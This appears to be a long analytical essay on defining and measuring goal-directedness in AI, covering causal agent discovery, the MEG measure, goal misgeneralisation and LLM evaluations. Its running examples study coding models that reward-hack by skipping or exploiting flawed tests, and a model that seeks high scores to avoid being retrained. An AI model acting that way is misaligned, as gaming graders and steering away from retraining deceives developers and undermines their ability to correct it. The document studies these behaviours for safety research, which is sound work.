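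Modelling an accurate notice as an observation causes a technical problem. The scoring rule would directly affect the notice, which already has its own mechanism, and Algorithm 1 reports an error when an ordinary variable has more than one mechanism. Kenton and colleagues also advise choosing variables so that no value of one rules out a value of another, and defining the notice as "a true statement of the scoring rule" breaks that advice. The notice therefore has to be text that could be false. If the marking scheme varies from task to task, the modeller can make the choice of scheme an ordinary variable that affects both the notice and the score.

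Kenton and colleagues' treatment of humans favours counting the notice as part of the mechanism. They classify humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed that their actions had different consequences, and they remark that natural language makes this easy to communicate. If telling a person about a new rule is a fair way to carry out a mechanism intervention, telling a model seems fair too. MacDermott and colleagues lend some support to this view by placing language models on the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, learning from others, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt. They also suggest that a model that adjusts its answers to a user's political leanings might have the goal of pleasing the user or getting more reward.

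A mechanism intervention only has to persist across the rounds that the modeller is studying. A notice that developers put in every prompt of a deployment does persist, even though each conversation starts afresh and reading the notice doesn't change the model's weights the way being told something changes a person's brain. A notice that varies from task to task behaves much more like an observation.

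Abel and colleagues think disputes of this kind have no neutral answer. They consider a policy that maps each situation to an action. One can say the policy adapts whenever its output changes, or that it is fixed because it always responds to the same input with the same action. They conclude that whether a system adapts depends on which changes one decides to count, and they call that choice arbitrary.

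But the choice isn't entirely arbitrary if the aim is to predict what a model will do. If one frozen model has memorised a response to each of the two notices and another works out what would score well, an experimenter who used only those notices couldn't tell them apart. A more unusual notice, such as one offering full marks to any program with a prime number of lines, could separate them. The guarantee behind the discovery procedure assumes that experimenters can impose any deterministic scoring rule, and the model with memorised responses would fail almost all such tests. Drawing the notice as an observation classifies both models as non-agents, even though they would behave very differently under a new grader.

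A model that cared only about C might also change its submission after the notice, because telling it that skipped tests lose marks suggests that the user wants the tests attempted. The new rule has to change the score without changing what the model thinks the user needs. Researchers who change what trained models believe about their graders face the same problem.

### Wanting the score for the sake of something else

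A model might seek a high score only because low-scoring models get retrained. The procedure can detect a goal in such a model only if the model can respond to information about its situation, either because its weights are still changing or because the modeller counts the prompt as part of the mechanism.

Suppose the chance that the model keeps K equals its score. Skipping then gives it a 0.9 chance of keeping K under the original rule and a 0.2 chance under the new one, while attempting gives it a 0.6 chance under both. So it switches from skipping to attempting when the rule changes, as a model that valued the score itself would. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change what the score leads to.

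| Scoring rule | What decides K | Model that values the score | Model that values K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips pass | High scores help | skip | skip |
| Skips fail | High scores help | attempt | attempt |
| Skips pass | A coin toss | skip | no preference |
| Skips fail | A coin toss | attempt | no preference |
| Skips pass | Low scores help | skip | attempt |
| Skips fail | Low scores help | attempt | skip |

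The coin toss makes K independent of G. The model's actions no longer affect whether it keeps its influence, so a model that values only K reverts to its default behavior and stops responding to the scoring rule. The arrow from the scoring rule is therefore not terminal, just as the mouse stopped responding to ice once its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese.

The arrow from K's mechanism survives because the model reverses its choice when low scores start to help, and K has no further effects in the graph to cut. If the grader ignored submissions, the model would have no reason to respond to how K is decided, so this arrow meets both conditions and is terminal. The procedure labels D a decision, K a utility and G a chance variable.

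Now suppose the experimenter records only submissions, correctness and scores. High scores still protect the model, but K isn't in the graph, so there is nothing downstream of G to cut. The model responds to every change in the scoring rule, so the arrow counts as terminal and the procedure labels G a utility. Kenton and colleagues state that, in general, if a utility is missing from the graph but some of its direct causes are present, their procedure labels those causes as utilities.

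K would become instrumental too if the model wants to keep its influence in order to bring about some later result, and we added that result to the graph. "Utility" here means the last thing in the graph that the system adapts for. Finding that a model's utility is its score therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the score to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both seeking the score for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something else, so a study could establish reward-seeking in their sense without settling which variable in the graph is the utility.

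Adding K makes the experiment harder. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and set each variable, and "keeps its influence" is too vague for that. A usable version might be whether the developers deploy this copy of the model or retrain it. The model also has to believe the announcement about the coin toss. If it suspects that scores still matter, it will keep seeking high scores, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it values the score for its own sake.

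### Which variables, and in how much detail

Even without a hidden motive, whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility can depend on which other variables are in the graph. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues imagine three people modelling how a designer's blueprint leads to a thermometer, and the thermometer to a correct or incorrect reading. The first includes all three variables and finds that the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility. The second leaves out the blueprint and finds that the thermometer is a decision made for the sake of correct readings. The third leaves out the readings and finds that the thermometer is the utility that the blueprint serves. Kenton and colleagues regard all three descriptions as reasonable.

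The same is true of the coding example if the system includes the developers. Suppose they rewrite the tests whenever they learn that users need something different. The training process alone does not respond to C, but training and developers together do. A reward hack is a failure if the agent is this combined system, whose goal is correct programs, and a success if the agent is the training run alone.

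The number of agents also depends on the graph's level of detail. The full graph of an actor-critic system contains two agents, the actor and the critic. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser graph, which they accept as equally accurate. It omits some of the variables and contains a single agent, with an incentive to control both the state of the environment and the reward. So if the coding model's training used an actor and a critic, the claim that "the training process pursues the score" would hold in the coarse graph. In the detailed graph, neither agent would have the score as its utility, because the actor pursues an estimate of the score and the critic pursues accuracy.

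It is less clear whether changing the level of detail can make agency disappear altogether. The paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers agents. On the forum, Kenton expected that merging variables might change the number of agents and the labels but would still leave at least one agent. Kenton had no results to support this. Abel and colleagues, citing the paper by Kenton and colleagues, claim that in some cases one reasonable set of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none.

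These positions may be compatible. Kenton's expectation was about merging variables, whereas the frozen model with a notice goes from non-agent to agent because the modeller moves the notice from the ordinary variables to the mechanisms. Leaving too much out of a graph can also hide an agent. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a man waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a graph that covers only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden.

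Abel and colleagues argue that judging a system's agency requires four prior choices: where the system's boundary lies, what would make it the source of its own actions, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Even the boundary can be drawn in more than one way. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity, and Nan Jiang's analysis of a learning algorithm whose boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers. A standing notice in a prompt could likewise count as part of the model or part of its surroundings. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

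Once the question is specific, however, the answer is not up to the modeller. Suppose someone wants to know how a deployed model will behave after its owners replace the grader. That question already determines most of the frame, since the weights are fixed and the model can learn of the change only through what it reads. Within that frame, whether its submissions follow the new scoring rule is a matter of fact.

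### Whether training produces policies that pursue reward

The definition can be used to classify these systems, but not to predict which of them reinforcement learning tends to produce. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained policies generally won't pursue their reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Such a system doesn't have to represent reward explicitly.

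Turner argues that reward in training makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens routines for noticing rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates to its network. Training hasn't strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about button-pressing, and less rubbish would end up in bins.

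Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a learner gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but they don't generally try to maximise it. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward under certain conditions, but Turner points out that those conditions don't hold for real systems, which can't try everything.

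The reply about selection works only as long as doing the task is what earns reward. When a grader accepts skipped tests, finishing the task is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. A policy that does whatever it expects to score well will beat one that sincerely attempts the task, and training should tend to find the higher-scoring policy. But a policy that skips tests out of blind habit scores just as well as long as the grader accepts skips. Selection by a faulty grader is therefore evidence that the winning policy doesn't pursue only the task, but it doesn't show that this policy represents reward.

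Turner's test also has trouble telling the same pair apart. A model with the habit gets reward without completing the task on every hard test, so it would look like a reward optimizer until somebody changed the scoring rule. The causal test is stricter because it requires the model's choice to change when the scoring rule does.

The essay is also more limited than its title suggests, because a note Turner added in 2023 restricts it to training methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning through a model of the world. Turner expected trained systems to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and acknowledged that a broad mixture of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. The essay left open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This matters a great deal for coding models, which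 are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already has thoughts such as "the grader will accept this", training can strengthen them. Turner has since accepted this point, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

A reviewer commenting beneath *Reward is not the optimization target* accepted its basic point, that it is not true by definition that learned policies pursue reward, so anyone who thinks they do needs to argue for it. The reviewer also had some sympathy with critics who thought that such arguments exist and that Turner had gone a bit too far.

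Turner agrees with Kenton and colleagues that one can't read a policy's goal off the reward that trained it, but for different reasons. For Kenton and colleagues, a frozen policy generally fails to meet the definition because it no longer changes, whatever is going on inside it. Turner's claim is about what training puts inside the policy. The essay *Two notions of a goal* (2025) helps to separate these reasons by distinguishing between choosing actions and learning from feedback. A system whose training has stopped only chooses actions, while one that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once. A coding model whose developers kept updating it in deployment would therefore never be frozen in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

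Choosing and learning can be hard to distinguish even after training stops. A training method that does no planning can still produce a network that plans, because planning is one way to earn reward, and the network can keep planning once its weights are fixed.

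## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Under the causal definition, a system either is an agent or isn't, and for a model with frozen weights the result can depend on whether the modeller represents the prompt as an observation or as part of a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure that needs no mechanism variables, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. It depends only on what the policy does in its environment, so it applies equally to frozen models and those still learning.

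Under Dennett's intentional stance, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system to the extent that the goal predicts what the system does. The measure quantifies how well the goal predicts this behaviour.

### What a goal predicts

To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, we first need to know what behaviour it predicts. MacDermott and colleagues build a family of predictions that covers every level of competence. If they predicted only the best possible behaviour, a single wrong turn would rule out cheese as a mouse's goal.

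Let U be the utility function under test. For each achievable average of U, the maximum entropy policy set, Π_U, contains the highest-entropy policy that achieves exactly that average, meaning the one whose actions are least predictable given what the system observes. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does at U.

When there is only one decision to make, every policy in the set has the same form:

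π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the system observes, d is an action, and E[U | d, s] is the average utility of taking that action in that situation. When the rationality parameter β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, better actions become more likely, and at infinity the system takes only the best ones. A negative β makes worse actions more likely.

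MEG is then the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting member of the set, minus the accuracy of blind guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and n_D is the number of actions available at decision D. The average is over the behaviour of the real policy, π. The log probability is near zero when the prediction gives high probability to the actions the system takes, and becomes very negative as that probability approaches zero.

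Take a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. (There is no ice in this version.) Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, so the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best-fitting prediction also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which requires

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8

and therefore β = log 2. Its expected log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two moves gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, with a log probability of 0, and would have a MEG of 0.69. That is the maximum for a choice between two actions. So a mouse that is right four times in five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum, which may seem harsh.

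Longer tasks need more work, because the value of an action depends on what the system will do afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues use a method called soft value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards, adding to each action's immediate utility the value of the choices that follow, on the assumption that the system makes those choices with the same β. Their algorithm for a known goal has five steps:

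1. Start with some value of β.
2. Use soft value iteration to work out the value of each action in each situation.
3. Turn those values into action probabilities with the formula above.
4. Compare average utilities. If the real policy does better than the predicted one, raise β; if it does worse, lower β.
5. Repeat until β settles, then report the improvement over guessing.

The difference in step 4 equals the slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β. Any local maximum of accuracy is also the global maximum, so the procedure finds the best β. For a perfectly optimal policy, β grows without limit, but MEG approaches a finite value.

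If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This version can get stuck at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower bound.

### Four results about the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. An earlier technique for inferring goals, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property if a known utility function is plugged directly into it. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the earlier technique's predictive accuracy would be −0.13 with payoffs of plus and minus 1 and −0.018 with payoffs of plus and minus 2, because it treats a change of units as a stronger desire for cheese.

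The second result is that MEG lies between zero and the sum of log n_D over all decisions. It is zero for a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Because the maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, a system facing a large problem can have a higher MEG than one that performs perfectly on a small problem.

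MEG is also zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect. If the grader in the coding example assigned scores at random, every model would have zero MEG for its score.

The last result concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. If a decision can influence a later variable only through an earlier one, the system's MEG for the earlier variable, allowing any utility function over it, is at least as high as its MEG for the later one. They conclude that a system directed at what happens next week must also be directed at what happens tomorrow, so a tester needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal.

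In the coding example of reward hacking, MEG computed on ordinary runs can't distinguish a model that cares about its score, G, from one that cares about whether it keeps its influence, K. The submission affects K only through G, so MEG for G will be at least as high as MEG for K even if the model cares only about K. If the chance of keeping influence equals the score, the two figures are identical. The causal procedure can separate the two motives by deciding K with a coin toss.

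### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. At each step there is a 0.3 chance that wind blows it one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

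The first experiment replaced a growing share of an optimal policy's moves with random ones, which made the policy look less goal-directed. MEG for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 with 10 per cent random moves to 0.95 at 30 per cent, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.001 at 80 per cent. When the algorithm could search for any goal over the squares, MEG fell from 26.1 at 10 per cent to 2.9 at 50 per cent and 0.10 at 80 per cent.

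The second experiment kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by lengthening the goal region. The last column is an average over several runs.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG when the algorithm searches for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MEG for the true reward drops as the region grows, apart from a small rise at the end, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. MEG for the goal found by search stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that counts only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a goal with lower MEG than the true reward, which shows that the lower bound isn't always tight.

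An optimal policy has a MEG of 37.8 for the one-square goal, but only 2.4 when one move in ten is made at random. A likely reason is that maximum entropy policies err less often where errors do more harm, whereas a policy with random moves mixed in errs just as often beside the cliff as in the open. A system can be pursuing a goal and still have a low MEG if its errors don't follow the pattern of a maximum entropy policy.

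### A model that hacks one task in ten

The definition can be applied to an imaginary reward hacker. The figures below are an illustration, not results from a real model.

A coding model receives a stream of tasks and can detect whether each task's tests are sound or flawed. It either solves the task honestly or hacks the tests. Only honest solutions pass sound tests, and only hacks pass flawed tests, because flawed tests expect a wrong answer. The score is 1 for passing and −1 for failing, and correctness is 1 for an honest solution and −1 for a hack. The model always solves the task honestly when the tests are sound and always hacks the tests when they are flawed.

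For score, this policy is the only optimal one, so MEG is 0.69 whatever the mixture of tasks. For correctness, the best available prediction is a model that usually solves the task but sometimes fails. If 10 per cent of the tests are flawed, that prediction has an expected log probability of 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, and MEG is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37.

| Tasks with flawed tests | MEG for score | MEG for correctness |
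|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 per cent | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 per cent | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50 per cent | 0.69 | 0 |

When 1 per cent of tasks have flawed tests, the two goals predict behaviour almost equally well, and a small sample may not distinguish them. A random batch of fifty tasks has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none with flawed tests, in which case both goals fit perfectly. Even a hack can be explained as a mistake by a policy that aims at correctness.

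An experimenter can break the tie by writing more flawed tests. If half the tests are flawed, the hacker's MEG for correctness drops to zero. A model that doesn't exploit flawed tests but fails 1 per cent of its tasks at random, regardless of the tests, also starts at 0.64, and its MEG doesn't change.

The result depends on how the grader works. If the flawed tests passed everything, including honest work, hacking would not raise the score, and the hacker's MEG for score at 10 per cent would be 0.62.

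MEG also doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. A model that hacked every task would never produce a correct program, but its MEG for correctness would be 0.69, the same as for a model that was always honest. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this. They regard MEG as measuring how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish the two can make MEG negative when a policy does worse than random.

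### Limits of a score taken from behaviour

The illustration worked because it included the right variables, and MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables as a limitation. Every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG for its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. If a model is strongly directed at something that the chosen variables leave out, its MEG will be misleadingly low. Coarse and fine-grained versions of the same variable can also give different results. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a model has no goals.

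"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also acknowledges that the MEG score holds only for the distribution of situations in which the system was observed. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and so get arbitrarily different scores. The paper suggests that computing MEG under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do for their own test, might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour, but it leaves this to future work. In practice, the tester also has to be able to run other policies in the environment, so recordings alone aren't enough, and the computation may be infeasible for large systems.

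However, MEG is the same whether or not a causal diagram includes mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw the mouse's diagram with or without these variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only when the diagram includes them, although the causal facts are the same.

MEG can be computed for the frozen model that reads a notice about grading without deciding whether the notice is an observation or a mechanism. Suppose half the prompts truthfully state that skipped tests pass and half that they fail, and the score is either 1 or −1. A model that adjusts its submission to the notice has a MEG of 0.69 for score. A model that skips tests out of habit scores 1 only half the time and has a MEG of zero. But if the notice in every prompt says that skipped tests pass, both models have a MEG of 0.69. A model that has memorised one response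 to each notice has a MEG of 0.69 whether or not the notices vary.

### Agents, devices and misgeneralised goals

MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, but the serious rival to "it wants a high score" is usually a simple habit. Orseau and colleagues had built that rival into their earlier measure. They average the predictions of many possible devices, each of which is a rule from inputs to outputs, and separately average the predictions of many possible agents, each with a goal and a rate of error. If M_d and M_a are the probabilities that the two averages give to the observed behaviour, and the observer starts out undecided, then

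P(agent | behaviour) = M_a / (M_a + M_d)

One experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle's next move could depend only on its last move and what was in front of it. Under the agent description, it could be heading for any of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one. The agent description was still more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. Neither description fitted random movement well, though the device description had a probability of 0.92.

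One of the triangles followed the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" explained its path far better than any of the four goals did, though an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid the walls. The coding model that skips whatever looks hard is similar. If skipping always scores, MEG doesn't distinguish the habit from a goal, while a measure that includes devices can at least compare the two explanations.

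A frozen policy can still count as an agent on this approach. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Without search, the network only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is still a much shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. By contrast, they follow Dennett in placing a thermostat on the borderline, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The hacker in the illustration is also borderline, since "hack if the tests are flawed, otherwise solve" is hardly longer than "get a high score". If there were thousands of kinds of grader, each needing a different exploit, the goal would be much shorter to state than the rule.

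Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how likely the observer initially thought each was.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this measure to define goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Formally, a policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The second condition excludes systems that have stopped working. In a small maze, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. A policy that had memorised a route, and moved at random when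 it started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.0674. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible starting probabilities for goals are hard to choose.

Their main experiments therefore relied on watching what trained systems did. They trained a system to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the system generally ignored it and ran to the end. Its goal could have been either to move right or to reach the wall at the end, and more runs of the original game could not have shown which. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the system ran on through it all 114 times, which supported moving right as the goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels made the system go for the coin much more often.

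Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralisation in that a reward hacker scores well on the reward that trained it, while a system that misgeneralises its goal scores badly. But if the coding model's owners fixed the flawed tests and the model kept hacking competently, its score would fall, and its behaviour would then count as goal misgeneralisation under this definition.

### Recovering a goal from what a system does

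Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, have studied the general form of this difficulty. Abel and colleagues cite one of the field's oldest results, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. MEG rules out this answer because every policy does equally well under a constant utility, so a constant utility predicts only random action. However, MEG can't distinguish between two non-constant goals that call for the same actions.

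Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer can't identify the true reward in a single fixed environment, but one who can intervene freely on how actions lead to outcomes can reconstruct it as fully as is theoretically possible. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for systems whose actions are partly random in the way maximum entropy models assume. If the reward is the same in two sufficiently different environments, behaviour in both determines it up to a constant.

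These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

False beliefs make it even harder to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. In one of Levine's examples, a drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a motorway as the delivery address. A drone with the goal of obstructing traffic might do the same. MEG can mislead in such cases because it uses the real effects of actions, not the effects the system expects. A coding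 model that tried to hack valid tests because it mistakenly believed they were flawed would fail every time. With the sign correction, its MEG for score would be −0.69, as though it were trying to fail.

Some researchers have nevertheless used the maximum entropy model to reconstruct what reward-hacking language models learned to pursue. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model trained on human feedback with the version from before that training. Their formula says that the trained model is more likely to give a response, relative to the original, the higher the reward for that response:

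π_trained(response) ∝ π_original(response) · exp(R(response)/β)

A second network is trained to tell the two models' responses apart, and its scores serve as an estimate of R. The estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or above. New models trained on the estimated reward performed about as well as the originals, with win rates within 2 percentage points of 50%.

Beigi and colleagues concede that several rewards can lead to the same policy, and claim only to explain how training changed the model's behaviour. That limit is sensible because the formula can be solved for R for nearly any two models, whether the trained model skips tests out of habit or because it reasons about its grader. The reconstructed reward shows what training favoured, which is useful for finding exploits, but it doesn't show that the model represents a reward.

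### Whether the goal is only in the eye of the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a measure such as MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples have straightforward answers. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. All behaviour is then equally directed at cheese, as they complain, but the shared value is zero, which they acknowledge in a footnote. In another, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. All policies then get the same utility, so MEG is zero. This doesn't seem to depend, as they think it does, on whether one counts the mouse as affecting its utility. They have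 a better point about capability, since a weak system may be strongly directed at a goal and still fail to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) responds by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow.

In the example of two mice after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and one might move away from the cheese as a bluff. A coding model is in much the same position when its developers patch each exploit as they find it. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. Game theory can handle the interaction, but the amount of computation grows exponentially. This is a serious practical limit, though a quantity can be objective and still be very hard to compute.

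Their strongest argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by some margin. One can always add another condition to a goal and ask whether the system wants the more specific version. In CliffWorld, for example, the policy fits "reach the nearest goal squares" better than it fits the reward its designers wrote. For the coding model, the candidates might include passing the tests, passing the tests it can see, and causing a pass to be recorded.

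MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internals might one day overcome some of the limits of studying its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this too, because different networks can realise the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence about language models, however, because the classifiers used only raw weights, whereas the method Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising uses a network's activity while it runs.

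Their conclusion is milder than their title. They don't think such measures are misguided, and would accept them as tools if researchers stated the assumptions openly and used the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer, though, to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that MEG already states its assumptions, because every value is relative to a named utility function or class of utility functions. Clark accepts that a high MEG therefore shows that behaviour is close to what maximising some objective would produce, but not that the objective is the system's own. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to Abel and colleagues' broader claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, arguing that agency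 would then belong to a perspective and not to the system.

That objection seems too strong for MEG. The observer chooses the candidate goals, the variables and the range of tasks, but the model's behaviour then determines the value. With 10 per cent of tests flawed, anyone who does the calculation will find that the hacker's behaviour fits the goal of score at 0.69 and the goal of correctness at 0.37. How finely to specify a goal can often be decided in the same way. "Pass the tests" and "make the record show that the tests passed" predict the same submissions until the model can edit the record without passing. What it does then depends on the model rather than on the observer, as it did for the system that ran through the wall in CoinRun.

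## What observation of models shows

A low MEG can mean that a system barely pursues a goal or that it is bad at achieving it. To separate the two, Tom Everitt and six colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

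A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated what the model could do.

### How much of its ability a model uses

The tests use simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but every reading contains random error. In the simplest task, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. To estimate what the model could achieve, the researchers had it measure a single block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

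With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and the tallest possible tower averages 17 cm. Suppose a model's measuring errors limit it to an average of 16.8 cm at best, and its towers actually average 16.35 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random towers divided by its possible gain, which is 1.35 / 1.8, or 0.75. A model with larger measuring errors that limited it to 16.35 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

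In the harder tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interference in its actions and Wikipedia passages to distract it. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of their abilities, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single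 conversation, so conversation length doesn't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with the encouragement it performed well below its ability.

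These models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because those kept inventing the environment's replies. A more basic limit is that the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model might measure each block once because brevity scored well in training. Similarly, a coding model that can solve a problem in isolation, but hacks the tests when it is part of a larger task, would get the same low figure for goal-directedness towards correct code whether it was pursuing the score or had a habit of taking shortcuts.

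### Decoding what a model represents

A model that pursues a goal as well as it can will still choose badly if it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore compares a model's actions with a picture of the world decoded from its network. The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97 per cent on 7 by 7 grids to 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids, and from 100 per cent on open floor to 67 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

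When the grid contained a key and a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Someone who saw only the grids with doors would have seen a flawless plan, and could not have known that the model also tended to move towards keys it didn't need.

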